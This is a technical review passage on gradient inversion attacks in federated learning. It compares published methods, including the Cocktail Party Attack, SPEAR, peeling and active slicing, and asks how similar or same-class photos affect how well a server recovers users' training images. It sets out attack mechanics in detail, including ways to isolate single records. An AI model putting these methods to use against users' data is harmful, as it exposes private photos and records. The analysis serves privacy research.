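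Kariyappa and colleagues first tested the attack on a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, using 64-by-64-pixel photos from Tiny-ImageNet. They compared the attack with Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching and averaged LPIPS over five batches of each size.

| Batch size | Gradient matching | Cocktail Party Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.182 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 0.368 | 0.164 |
| 64 | 0.620 | 0.217 |
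| 128 | 0.687 | 0.232 |
| 256 | 0.720 | 0.388 |

The Cocktail Party Attack paper attributes the attack's advantage over gradient matching to having fewer values to search for. With 64 photos, gradient matching adjusts 786,432 pixel values, while the attack adjusts the 4,096 entries of $U$. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the advantage had disappeared by a batch size of 256, where the two methods scored 0.610 and 0.614.

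On VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the attack scored 0.483 for batches of 32 and 0.509 for batches of 1,024. Gradient matching scored 0.536 for batches of 32 and ran out of memory above 256. The attack's score barely changed as batches grew, but an average near 0.5 probably includes many poor reconstructions. The embeddings were nearly perfect in most cases, so turning them back into images probably caused much of the loss in quality.

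Kariyappa and colleagues also removed each term from the attack's objective in turn. LPIPS rose only from 0.081 to 0.092 without the non-Gaussianity term, but to 0.368 without the image prior. Without the independence penalty, the attack returned the same image several times and LPIPS rose to 0.546. They give the batch size for this test as 32, but 0.081 is about half their main result for that size and almost equals their result for batches of eight, so one of the figures may be mislabelled. Either way, the attack depends most on the independence penalty, which pushes its outputs to differ. None of these experiments tested the attack on correlated photos.

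### What uncorrelated outputs lose

If two photos are correlated, two strictly uncorrelated outputs can't both equal them. Kariyappa and colleagues don't work out how much this costs, but it is straightforward to calculate for two photos with correlation $r$, each scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated. Rescaling both to unit variance and recombining them equally gives the uncorrelated pair closest to the originals. The correlation between each output and its photo is then

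$$\frac{\sqrt{1+r}+\sqrt{1-r}}{2},$$

which is 0.97 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.85 at $r = 0.9$.

The loss grows with the number of similar photos. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) proves which whitening keeps the outputs as close as possible to the original variables. For $B$ photos that all have correlation $r$ with one another, that result implies a best average match of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+(B-1)r}+(B-1)\sqrt{1-r}}{B}.$$

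For twenty photos, this is 0.83 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.51 at $r = 0.9$. These are best cases for the attacker, because the attacker can't tell which of the many uncorrelated sets is closest to the true photos.

At $r = 0.9$, the best output for the first of two photos is about $1.94x_1 - 1.22x_2$, which amplifies that photo and subtracts the other. Whatever the photos share, such as the child's face, fades, while small differences, such as a moved hand, stand out. An attacker who suspected this could add the two outputs, which would cancel the differences and bring back the shared part.

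The attack penalizes correlated outputs rather than forbidding them, so it could in principle do better than these figures, but the penalty is steep. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, reran the attack on fully connected networks with $T = 12.4$. At that setting, a pair of outputs contributes about 3.5 to the average if its correlation is 0.1, about 490 if it is 0.5, and about 70,000 if it is 0.9. In a batch of 64, one pair with a correlation of 0.9 would add about 35 to an average that would otherwise be close to 1. The search will therefore probably accept mildly correlated outputs but reject the true answer for a burst of photos.

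### When the error signals also match

The mixing weights in $A$ can also prevent an attacker from separating records, whichever method the attacker uses. Each column of $A$ holds one record's error signals. If two records have the same error signals, every unit gives them equal weight, so the gradients contain only the sum of the two records.

This happens at the final layer of a classifier that makes the same prediction for every record, as an untrained model nearly does. There, as in label counting, the error signal for class $k$ is $p_k - 1$ for records of that class and $p_k$ for all others, so all records of one class have identical error signals. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the features (the final layer's inputs) over the records of class $k$, and let $S$ be their sum over the whole batch. Then

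$$B\,G_k = p_k S - S_k.$$

The gradient depends on the records only through these class sums, so no algorithm can use this layer alone to tell records of the same class apart.

If a model gives each of three classes a probability of one third on the earlier batch of four records, with labels 0, 0, 0 and 1, the gradient for the absent class 2 is $S/12$, which gives the attacker $S$. The equation for class 1 then gives $S_1$, the exact features of the only record in that class. The equation for class 0 gives only the sum of the other three records' features, so those remain blended.

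The same steps work for any batch in which at least one class is absent, which is nearly always true with ImageNet's thousand classes. If every class is present, the equations do not determine $S$. Adding any vector $v$ to $S$ and $p_k v$ to each $S_k$ leaves the gradient unchanged, so the attacker learns the class sums only up to that shift.

Earlier layers keep more information. A ReLU unit passes on an error signal only for records that activate it, so two records of one class have different error signals if they activate different units. Unrelated photos do this often and near-duplicates rarely. To see the effect, one can write the mixture of two photos as

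$$\alpha_1 x_1^\top + \alpha_2 x_2^\top = \tfrac12(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)(x_1+x_2)^\top + \tfrac12(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)(x_1-x_2)^\top,$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are their columns of $A$. The difference between the photos enters the gradient multiplied by the difference between their error signals. If both are small, their product is very small.

The table below shows roughly how strong this second part is compared with the first. The calculation assumes a wide ReLU layer with random weights, many classes and a model that makes the same prediction for every photo.

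| Two photos | Correlation between photos | Cosine between error signals | Strength of difference relative to shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, different classes | 0 | about 0 | 100% |
| Unrelated, same class | 0 | 0.50 | 58% |
| Similar, different classes | 0.9 | about 0 | 23% |
| Similar, same class | 0.9 | 0.86 | 6% |
| Near-duplicates, same class | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1% |

In this setting, a shared class hinders the attacker much less than a strong resemblance does, and the two together hinder it most. Experiments that put four unrelated dogs in a batch test only the case in the second row. If the server receives an exact gradient, the attacker can in principle use even the 1% in the last row, but a small amount of noise could hide it.

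### What the mixture still reveals

An attacker who can't separate the photos may not need to. Suppose each photo $x_i$ consists of a shared picture $\mu$ and its own deviation $\varepsilon_i$. The bias gradient of unit $k$ is the average of its error signals, so dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives

$$\frac{\sum_i \delta_{ki}\,x_i}{\sum_i \delta_{ki}} = \mu + \sum_i \alpha_{ki}\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{ki} = 1.$$

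Bouros and Liavas prove that the weights $\alpha_{ki}$ sum to one whenever the bias gradient isn't zero, so the shared picture appears at full strength whatever the individual weights are.

If a unit's error signals all have the same sign, the weights are positive and the result is a weighted average of the photos. This happens with a batch of one class in an untrained network with one hidden layer, where each photo's error signal at a given unit is either zero or about the same as the others'. Twenty portraits taken from one angle might then average into a recognisable face without optimisation. Photos of a child running around a garden would give a blur, perhaps with a clear background. In a batch of mixed classes, positive and negative error signals can nearly cancel, which makes the weights large and magnifies the deviations.

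For a convolutional network, the same division gives an average embedding, which the attacker would still have to turn into a picture. At the final layer, the attacker can get the average features of each class by combining the class sums with the label counts from the bias gradient. If all twenty photos have the label "child", every row of the final layer's weight gradient is a multiple of the same average.

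The gradient can also reveal the span of the batch, which is the set of all images that can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of its photos. The rows of $G$ always lie in this span, and their combinations cover all of it if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). An attacker who already has a particular photo could test whether it lies in the span without separating the batch's photos from one another. Twenty photos span only 20 of the 12,288 dimensions of a Tiny-ImageNet picture, so an unrelated photo would be very unlikely to fit exactly.

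### Searching within the span

Bouros and Liavas use the span to improve gradient matching. Their attack still searches for dummy images whose gradient matches the user's, but it also constrains the inputs to each fully connected layer to lie in the space recovered from that layer's gradient. In the linear version, this space is the span. The affine version uses a slightly smaller space, containing only the combinations whose weights add up to one. A "hard" constraint builds the dummy images from these combinations, so for a batch of 20, the search has about 20 unknowns per image instead of 12,288. A "soft" constraint instead penalises images that leave the space.

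Neither constraint requires the photos to be uncorrelated, so both should work better on batches of similar photos, but the tests again used benchmark images. On Tiny-ImageNet with batches of 64, the soft affine version reached an LPIPS of 0.067, against 0.229 for the Cocktail Party Attack and 0.329 for plain gradient matching. That network used LeakyReLU, which lets a weak signal through even when a unit is inactive. With ordinary ReLU, the soft affine version did worse than the Cocktail Party Attack, scoring 0.563 against 0.230. Bouros and Liavas explain that ten or fewer units in the second layer were active, too few to reveal the space for a batch of that size.

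Without an independence penalty, the new attack sometimes reconstructed one photo twice and missed another. Bouros and Liavas found that assuming too large a batch helped. For a true batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, setting the soft affine version's batch size to 32 improved its LPIPS from 0.161 to 0.034, mostly because duplicates could fill the extra slots. This score counts only the 16 best reconstructions and assumes that the attacker can discard the rest. With a real burst of photos, the attacker would struggle to tell whether two similar outputs were two frames or one frame recovered twice.

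Similar photos can also mislead an attacker about the batch size. With a noiseless gradient, the attacker can normally infer the batch size from the rank of $G$, the number of independent directions among its rows. An exact duplicate adds no new direction, and a near-duplicate adds one so weak that noise could hide it. The attacker would then assume too few photos. In the tests, assuming too few generally made reconstruction worse. When Bouros and Liavas ran the soft linear version on a batch of 16 images with the assumed batch size set to 12, its LPIPS rose from 0.077 to 0.307, even though they scored it on just 12 reconstructions.

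For VGG-16, the two hard and two soft versions restore a mild penalty on similarity between embeddings. Bouros and Liavas justify the penalty by arguing that embeddings tend to be weakly correlated. This is plausible for a random ImageNet batch but much less so for photos of one child, because a network that recognises objects should give similar embeddings to pictures of the same thing.

In these tests, the hard linear version was much more accurate when the attacker knew the labels. For batches of 128, the cosine similarity between true and recovered embeddings rose from 0.676 to 0.982. The Cocktail Party Attack, which does not use labels, scored 0.933 with or without them. A server that first counts the labels might therefore gain much of this improvement, including for batches with repeated classes.

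### Separation without independent images

*SPEAR* (2024) introduced an attack that uses the zeros created by ReLU units, rather than independence, to choose among the many possible unmixings. About half the units in an untrained layer are inactive for any given record, so about half of that record's error signals are zero. A blend of several records' error signals has far fewer zeros. The attack factorises $G$, tries many possible directions for unmixing it, and keeps those that produce enough zeros. It then uses the bias gradient to find the right scale and checks that the recovered inputs would activate the same units.

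The method requires the inputs to be linearly independent, and the error signals must be too. This is a much weaker condition than statistical independence, since two photos with a correlation of 0.99 can satisfy it. In one experiment on the first layer of a fully connected network, every batch held 20 Tiny-ImageNet photos of a single class. The attack recovered 98% of these batches up to numerical error, compared with 99% of ordinary batches.

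The original attack becomes impractical above about 25 records because its running time grows exponentially with the number of records. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random trials with an optimisation method from dictionary learning, which represents data as combinations of a few unknown building blocks. With a layer of 4,000 units, it recovered all 100 test batches of 150 CIFAR-10 images each. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so each batch must have contained many photos with the same label.

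None of these batches consisted of near-duplicates, which could make the search harder. In a layer of 200 units with random weights, about 100 units would be active for one of two unrelated photos but not the other. If the two photos had a correlation of 0.99, only about nine units would differ. The estimate of running time in *SPEAR* also assumes that each record's pattern of active units is random and independent of the others. Dependence between photos might therefore increase computing time, even where exact recovery remains possible.

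Wang, Lee and Lei (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, likewise need only linearly independent records. They show that the network's activation function matters. If the units are linear, the gradient reveals just one weighted sum of the records, and if the units square their input, it reveals the span but not the individual records. With common activations such as ReLU or tanh, the server can combine the gradient with its knowledge of the random weights to estimate a three-dimensional table of numbers,

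$$\sum_i \lambda_i\; x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i,$$

whose entries are weighted sums of products of three input values. Unlike a table of products of two values, this one can be split into its separate records in only one way, provided the records are linearly independent.

Their bound on the reconstruction error also grows as records become more alike. For two records of equal length with cosine similarity $r$, it is proportional to $1/(1-r)$, so it is 10 times as large at $r = 0.9$ as for unrelated records ($r = 0$), and 100 times as large at $r = 0.99$. Because this is an upper bound, the actual error may grow more slowly. The theorem covers only very small batches, of roughly the fourth root of the number of input values, and the main experiments used two artificial records with $r = 0$.

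Signal processing also has methods for sources that depend on one another, but most of their conditions fit a burst of photos poorly. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces independence with the requirement that knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another. This still implies zero correlation, so it rules out correlated images such as two photos of the same child. *Adaptive Blind Separation of Two Dependent Sources* (2019) allows dependence between two sources if their joint distribution has certain symmetries, which photos may not have. The method in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) needs observations from several settings in which the scale of the sources changes. A server might get similar observations from the same batch over several rounds, as each record's error signals grow or shrink, but the user would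 have to train on exactly the same photos each time.

A more natural candidate is determinant maximisation, the approach in *Biologically-Plausible Determinant Maximization Neural Networks for Blind Separation of Correlated Sources* (2022). Methods of this kind use the known range of the signals, and pixel values have a fixed range. They look for sources that spread out as widely as possible within that range, so separating two photos would require some pixels that are bright in one and dark in the other. Moderately similar photos might meet this condition, but consecutive video frames usually wouldn't. No published work appears to apply any of these four methods to gradients.

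## Analysis and tests: exact recovery of single records from a batch

The Cocktail Party Attack is designed to separate all the photos in a batch at once. An attacker can also look for a unit that only one photo activates, because that unit's gradient contains an exact copy of the photo.

### When only one record activates a unit

In a fully connected layer with ReLU, a unit (also called a neuron) is inactive for a record $x$ unless $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ is positive. An inactive unit has an error signal of zero, so the record adds nothing to its gradient. If record $i$ is the only one in the batch that activates unit $k$, the unit's weight gradient $G_k$ and bias gradient $h_k$ have one term each:

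$$G_k = \frac{\delta_{ki}}{B}\,x_i, \qquad h_k = \frac{\delta_{ki}}{B}, \qquad \frac{G_k}{h_k} = x_i.$$

The server doesn't need to know the error signal $\delta_{ki}$ or the batch size, because both cancel when it divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient. Suppose a photo in a batch of 20 has a pixel of value 0.60 and an error signal of −0.05. The weight gradient for that pixel is −0.0015, the bias gradient is −0.0025, and their ratio is 0.60. The same division recovers every other pixel, up to rounding error. The other 19 photos can have any labels and resemble this one to any degree, as long as none of them activates the unit.

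The ratio gives the layer's input, which in a convolutional network is an embedding, not the photo itself. In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) work back from this embedding through the convolutional layers to the image.

### Which records a unit can isolate

*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) describes a geometric limit on this kind of attack. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per input value. The equation $w_k \cdot x + b_k = 0$ defines a flat boundary, and the unit is active on one side of it. To isolate a record, the boundary must separate it from all the others, which is possible only if the record is a corner of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every point. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the shape of a rubber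 band stretched around them.

A record inside the hull is a weighted average of other records. For example, if a lamp slowly brightens one side of a room, the second of three video frames may be the exact average of the first and third. Then $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ for the second frame is the average of its values for the other two. Whenever that average is positive, at least one of the other two values is positive too, so the second frame is never the only frame to activate a unit.

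When records have few input values, most of them lie inside the hull. Diana and colleagues show that if records are spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, the expected number of corners grows no faster than $B^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$. In two dimensions this is the cube root of $B$, so a batch eight times as large has about twice as many corners. As batches grow, the share of records that an attacker can isolate falls towards zero. This limits attackers most on tables with few columns, which include many medical and financial datasets.

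The limit is much looser for photos. Twenty photos with 12,288 pixel values each are normally all corners, because none is an exact average of the others. An attacker can isolate one if some unit's boundary happens to separate it from the rest.

If every unit were active for a random half of the records, this would almost never happen. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, put the chance that a given unit isolates one of 100 records at about $10^{-28}$. They explain that real units behave differently because records have a common component, such as overall brightness. Writing each record as the batch mean $\bar x$ plus a deviation $d_i$ gives

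$$w_k \cdot x_i + b_k = (w_k \cdot \bar x + b_k) + w_k \cdot d_i.$$

The part in brackets is the same for every record. If it is large and positive, nearly all records activate the unit. If it is negative, only records with an unusual deviation activate it. These rarely active units are the ones that isolate records.

Similarity between photos can therefore help the attacker, up to a point. The table below gives the expected number of units, out of 1,000, that isolate one photo from a batch of 20. The calculation assumes random weights, zero biases and the same cosine similarity between the raw pixel values of every pair of photos.

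| Cosine similarity between photos | Units that isolate a photo |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 18 |
| 0.999 | 6 |

Even at 0.99, there are nearly as many isolating units as photos. But the calculation treats all the photos as equally unusual. In a real burst, some frames may lie almost exactly between their neighbours, like the middle frame in the lamp example, and very few units would isolate those frames.

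### Subtracting a record and repeating

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi get past the convex-hull limit by removing records as they recover them. Suppose that photo A alone activates one unit, A and B activate a second, and A, B and C activate a third. The first unit's ratio gives A. The server has its own copy of the model, so it can compute A's contribution to every unit's gradient and subtract it. That leaves only B's contribution in the second unit's gradient, so that unit's ratio gives B. After the server subtracts B's contribution too, the third unit's ratio gives C. Removing a corner shrinks the hull and turns points that were inside it into new corners.

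To subtract a record, the server also needs its label. It tries each possible label, computes the bias gradient the record would produce, and keeps the label whose gradient matches the observed one. The other records' labels don't affect this test, so it works equally well if all twenty photos are labelled "child".

The server can use the same comparison to check whether a ratio is a genuine record or a blend of several. If no label reproduces the observed bias gradient, the server rejects the ratio, because subtracting a false record would introduce an error into every later step. The check also helps with tabular data, where an attacker can't judge a reconstruction by eye.

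The procedure resembles the decoding of Luby Transform codes, which rebuild a message from sums of randomly chosen pieces. The guarantee that decoding will probably succeed requires the pieces in each sum to be random. In a neural network, the records determine which units they activate, and similar records tend to activate the same ones. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi acknowledge that the guarantee may not apply to neural networks.

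The tests used a passive server and a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU units and random starting weights. Each user sent one FedSGD gradient. The table shows the average percentage of records recovered.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
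| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100 | 72.2 | 4.8 |
| Phone motion sensors (HARUS) | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 67.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

At a batch size of 128, passive recovery is near-complete only for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, although the paper's conclusion describes it as near-complete for batches of up to 128. Recovery often drops sharply as batches grow because later recoveries can depend on earlier ones. Each subtraction can expose further records, but the process stops once every remaining active unit responds to at least two unrecovered records.

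The table's comparison between datasets is only suggestive about whether similar records are safer, because the experiments did not vary correlation or class skew, and the datasets also differ in image size, brightness and contrast. Handwritten digits look more alike than ImageNet photos, but they may be harder to isolate because they have too little in common. Most of their pixels are black, which adds nothing to $w_k \cdot x$, and their strokes fall in different places. Photographs have a common brightness that makes some units rarely active.

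### Unusual records come out first

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi traced one run with 1,024 units, a batch of 256 records and random weights that the server had not tampered with. Five passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records, a total of 61, before the process stopped. An attacker who isolated records without subtracting them would have recovered only the first 17.

Most of the 61 were atypical. The paper scores a record's atypicality by summing $1/p_k$ over the units it activates, where $p_k$ is the share of the batch that activates unit $k$. A record scores highly if it activates units that few others do. Activating such units is close to the condition for isolating a record, so the definition partly builds in the link between atypicality and recovery. But in a batch of 512 ImageNet photos, those that activated the rarest units were also visibly different from the rest, and darker.

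An average recovery rate can therefore give a poor idea of the risk to a particular photo. If a phone's batch holds nineteen portraits of a child and one picture of a hospital letter, the letter is probably the easiest to recover and may also be the most sensitive. The portraits are harder to isolate from one another, but each could still reveal what the child looks like.

### What a blend of near-duplicates reveals

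An attacker can learn a great deal from two similar frames without isolating either. Suppose that two consecutive frames are the only records that activate a unit. A certain pixel has the value 0.60 in the first frame and 0.64 in the second. The frames' error signals, divided by the batch size, are 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio for that pixel is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.64}{0.3 + 0.2} = \frac{0.308}{0.5} = 0.616.$$

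This differs from the true values by only 0.016 and 0.024. The ratio is exact where the frames are identical, as on a bare wall. A hand that moved between the frames would appear twice, as in a double exposure, but the attacker would still see the room and probably the child's face.

If the two weights have opposite signs, the result no longer lies between the values in the two frames. Weights of 0.3 and −0.2 give 0.52 for the same pixel, which is darker than in either frame. Weights of 0.3 and −0.29 nearly cancel and give −0.56, which is not a possible pixel value. A static background would appear unchanged, but even slight differences between the frames elsewhere would be greatly magnified.

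Labels largely determine which of these happens. On an untrained network with one hidden layer, two frames with the same label have nearly equal error signals at any unit they both activate. If one frame is labelled "cake" and the other "balloon", their signals have opposite signs about half the time. A batch that is both correlated and class-skewed is therefore the most likely to reveal the shared scene clearly.

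The check for genuine records could still reject this blend. It tests whether a single record could have produced the observed bias gradient, which is 0.5 in the example. A single frame that looked like the blend would produce a value between 0.2 and 0.3, so no label would fit. Two exact copies of a photo with the same label would also fail, because their bias gradient is twice what one copy would produce, and the server would discard the ratio even though it is the exact photo.

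Rejecting blends is correct for this attack, because subtracting one would leave errors. But an attacker who only wants to see the scene can skip the check and look at the ratios. Many units would give slightly different blends of the same two frames, and the attacker would easily notice the cluster of near-identical pictures. The recovery rates above count only records that pass the check, so they leave out this leakage.

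The attacker may also be able to separate the two frames, because even near-duplicates usually differ in a few of the units they activate. Once the server has subtracted the rest of the batch, only one of the two frames contributes to the gradient of each of those units.

### What other exact methods require

The random search in *SPEAR* relies on inactive units instead of rarely active ones. For a batch of $B$ records, it repeatedly picks $B-1$ units at random. If one record leaves all of them inactive, their gradients mix only the other $B-1$ records, which is enough to work out how to separate the missing one. Each record leaves about half the units inactive, so roughly one random group in 26,000 works for a batch of 20, and one in 670,000 for a batch of 25. The running time therefore grows exponentially with batch size.

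Besides linear independence, *SPEAR* requires a batch no larger than either the number of input values or the number of units. Near-duplicates make suitable groups of units rarer, because a group can separate a frame from its near-duplicate only if it includes a unit that the duplicate activates and the frame does not.

*SPEAR++* searches faster, but it still needs many more units than records. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 units, it recovered every test batch of 65 records, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 units, it recovered 7% of batches of 210. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi give its maximum for 1,000 units as about 65 records, which overlooks the partial success at 100. Their own results are hard to compare with these because they count individual records, whereas *SPEAR++* counts whole batches.

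Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, treat the task as the hidden subset sum problem from cryptography. The attacker knows several sums, each of an unknown subset of unknown numbers, and must find the numbers and the subsets. Here the numbers are pixel values, and each subset is the set of records that activate a given unit. Li and colleagues used methods from lattice cryptography to exactly recover 40 CIFAR-10 images, all labelled "cat", and 40 handwritten eights.

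This shows that exact recovery can be possible even when records share a label, but the analysis greatly simplifies the problem by assuming that every active record has a weight of exactly one. Real error signals vary between records. Li and colleagues leave the general case to future work and expect it to take much longer to solve. The assumption is more realistic for a single-class batch on an untrained network with one hidden layer, because all the records that activate a unit have almost the same error signal, which the server can estimate and divide out.

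The method can't separate two frames that activate the same units, since they appear only as a sum. Its running time also grows roughly as $B^9$, so doubling the batch size multiplies it by about 500.

An active server can isolate records by giving many units the same weights but different biases, so that their boundaries cut the batch into parallel slices. Subtracting the rescaled gradients of neighbouring units leaves only the records in the slice between them. Over several rounds, the server narrows the slices until each holds one record. *Cutting Through Privacy* gives a bound under which halving the distance between the two closest records adds only about one round, so similarity between records offers little protection against an active server that can run more rounds.

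It is hard for an attacker to know when to stop slicing. The attack in *Cutting Through Privacy* stops at a preset slice width, and if two records are closer together than that, it returns a false record that blends them. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this on house-sale data, where many records lie close together. With the width set too large, the earlier attack recovered at most 1,000 records and returned about 420 blends, which the attacker could not distinguish from the real records.

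*No More Guessing* adds a test for whether a slice holds only one record. The server changes the model's last layer between rounds, which changes each record's error signal. The gradient of a slice with one record then changes only in length, while the gradient of a slice with two linearly independent records also changes direction, because the records' proportions in it change. For near-duplicates, the direction would change very little, so the test would depend on the precision of the arithmetic.

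The table compares what the methods assume. None of them requires the records to have different labels.

| Method | Server | Independence required | Role of inactive units | Difficulty with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract and repeat | Passive or active | None | All but one remaining record must leave a unit inactive | Few units isolate either record |
| *SPEAR* and *SPEAR++* | Passive | Records, and their error signals | About half the error signals must be zero | Separating them takes a longer search |
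| Hidden subset sum | Passive | Patterns of active units | Weights must be zero or one | Records with the same pattern stay merged |
| Verifiable slicing | Active | Records within a slice | The server chooses the boundaries | Slices must be narrower and arithmetic more precise |

Exact duplicates break the independence conditions, but this does little to protect them. Two identical photos activate the same units, so their gradients add up to the gradient of one photo with a combined error signal. *SPEAR* or the slicing attack could still recover the photo, though the attacker might not realise that the batch contained it twice.

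## Controlled experiments: reconstructing images that share a class

When the model is a convolutional network, a passive server usually has to search for the images by gradient matching. A few researchers have tested how well this works when several images in a batch share a class. Some found that repeated classes make reconstruction much worse, and others found that they make it slightly better.

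### Four images and one label

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test. They varied how many images shared a label in batches of four CIFAR-10 images. They then gave the attacker the correct labels and reconstructed the images with Geiping and colleagues' attack.

| Images sharing a label | PSNR | LPIPS | Cosine between one image's gradient and the batch's | PSNR if same-label images came back as their average |
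|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.03 | 0.056 | −0.03 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 19.95 | 0.073 | 0.74 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 18.36 | 0.090 | 0.90 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 14.03 | 0.182 | 0.95 | 13.3 |

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. The drop of 8 dB from the first row to the last therefore means about six times the squared error.

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the images are unrelated, their pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range (about right for CIFAR-10), and any image whose label is unique still scores 22.03. With two or three matching labels, the attack did better than a plain average, so it was still partly separating the images, but with four it beat the average by less than one decibel.

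The cosines help explain why. Suppose the attacker fills all four places in the dummy batch with copies of one true image. Ignoring batch normalisation, the batch then has the same gradient as that image alone. If all four true images share a label, this gradient has a cosine of 0.95 with the observed gradient, so the distance the attacker tries to minimise is only 0.05. The search can come close to a perfect match without finding the other three images. Their distinguishing details affect only the remaining distance, and the preference for smooth images or an imperfect search can easily hide that effect.

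The cosine of −0.03 in the first row is surprisingly low. The batch gradient is the average of four image gradients, and if these were unrelated and equal in length, each would have a cosine of 0.5 with the average. The chosen image's gradient may have been much shorter than the others. If so, the contrast between the first row and the rest partly reflects the choice of image.

Guo and colleagues also support their explanation with a formal proposition. It states that, of two versions of a model, data are harder to recover from the one on which different batches produce more similar gradients. The experiment varies the labels in a batch, not the model, so the proposition supports the result only by analogy. Similar gradients don't make recovery impossible in principle, since *SPEAR* exactly recovered nearly all of its single-class batches.

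The experiment is small, with one attack, one dataset and apparently one batch per condition. The batches contain different pictures, some of which may be harder to reconstruct regardless of whether they share a class. Guo and colleagues had already noticed that the attack did worse on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100 when batches were large. This fits the explanation that shared classes make reconstruction harder, because their 64 CIFAR-10 images came from ten classes, while their 64 CIFAR-100 images all had different labels. However, the two datasets differ in other ways.

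In tests, repeated labels did not affect an active attack in which the server slices the batch by a measure such as brightness. With 1,000 slices, the attack recovered 60 of the 64 CIFAR-10 images in a batch, though near-duplicates would need narrower slices.

### Wrong labels and merged images

When several images in a batch share a label, an attacker who doesn't know the labels may assign wrong ones, and may be unable to separate the images even with the right ones. An experiment by Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, helps to distinguish these two problems. They compared Yin and colleagues' GradInversion, which lists each class at most once, with their own attack, which estimates how often each label occurs. Both attacks tried to reconstruct batches of 16 ImageNet images from the gradients of LeNet, a small convolutional network.

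Geng and colleagues describe repetition in two ways. "Repetition" is the number of extra copies of a single label, so a repetition of three means four images share one label and the other 12 each have their own label. "Rep Amount" is the number of times each label in the batch occurs. The table below restates both and gives the PSNR of each attack, and its last column gives the same rough calculation as before.

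| Labels in the batch of 16 | GradInversion | Geng and colleagues | If same-label images came back as their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 19.96 | 20.03 | 20.0 |
| One label twice | 10.64 | 19.12 | 19.4 |
| One label three times | 5.23 | 18.26 | 18.9 |
| One label four times | 4.15 | 17.05 | 18.3 |
| Every label twice | 3.89 | 13.63 | 15.1 |
| Every label four times | 3.95 | 12.16 | 13.3 |

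The two attacks performed about equally well when all the labels were different. Repeating a single label lowered GradInversion's reconstruction quality by more than nine decibels and the other attack's by less than one. Most of GradInversion's drop therefore came from wrong labels.

One wrong label can degrade the reconstruction of a whole batch because no set of images can then match the true gradient. Suppose two of the 16 images belong to class A, but the attacker lists A only once and wrongly adds class B. On an untrained model with hundreds of classes, the last layer's bias gradient for A is about −2/16. A dummy batch with a single A label can't produce a value below −1/16, because the model's average predicted probability for A can't be negative. The search keeps changing the images to reduce a mismatch it can't remove, which can distort even the images with correct labels.

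GradInversion's lowest scores exaggerate the difference between the attacks. A plain grey square would score at least six decibels against any photograph, so an output that scores four is already useless, and an even lower score means little.

In Geng and colleagues' own attack, where the labels are mostly right, the score fell from 19.1 to 17.1 in batches where at least 12 of the 16 images had a label that no other image shared. When every label occurred four times, the score was 12.2. Geng and colleagues report that images with the same label were reconstructed as a fusion, with the outlines of similar images visible. The last column supports this description, since averaging alone would account for most of the fall.

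Label errors can explain only part of the rest. When every label occurred twice, the attack identified 98.4% of ImageNet labels correctly in batches of 16, which is about one wrong label in every four batches. Even if each error caused as large a loss as the first error did in GradInversion, the average loss would be about 2.4 decibels, but the actual loss was 6.4. The label accuracies are less reliable when every label occurred four times, because Geng and colleagues print the same seven figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One row is probably a copying error.

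They also found that an attacker does better with gradients from several updates on the same batch. When the images in a batch had different labels, using three updates instead of one raised PSNR from 20.0 to 23.5. Using several updates might also help separate images of the same class if training changes their error signals in different ways, but they report multi-update results only for batches without repeated labels.

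### Why some studies find skewed batches easier

In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) appear to contradict these results. They write that attacks can effectively reconstruct an entire batch when its records belong to only one or two classes. Their example is a batch of 16 from a dataset with "low interclass variation", such as faces or digits. They cite a 2020 study by Wei and several co-authors for this finding.

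The quoted phrase refers to differences between classes, but images within a class are also fairly alike in both examples. In face recognition, each class is usually one person, so a single-class batch could be 16 photos of the same face, unlike a CIFAR-10 batch of unrelated dogs.

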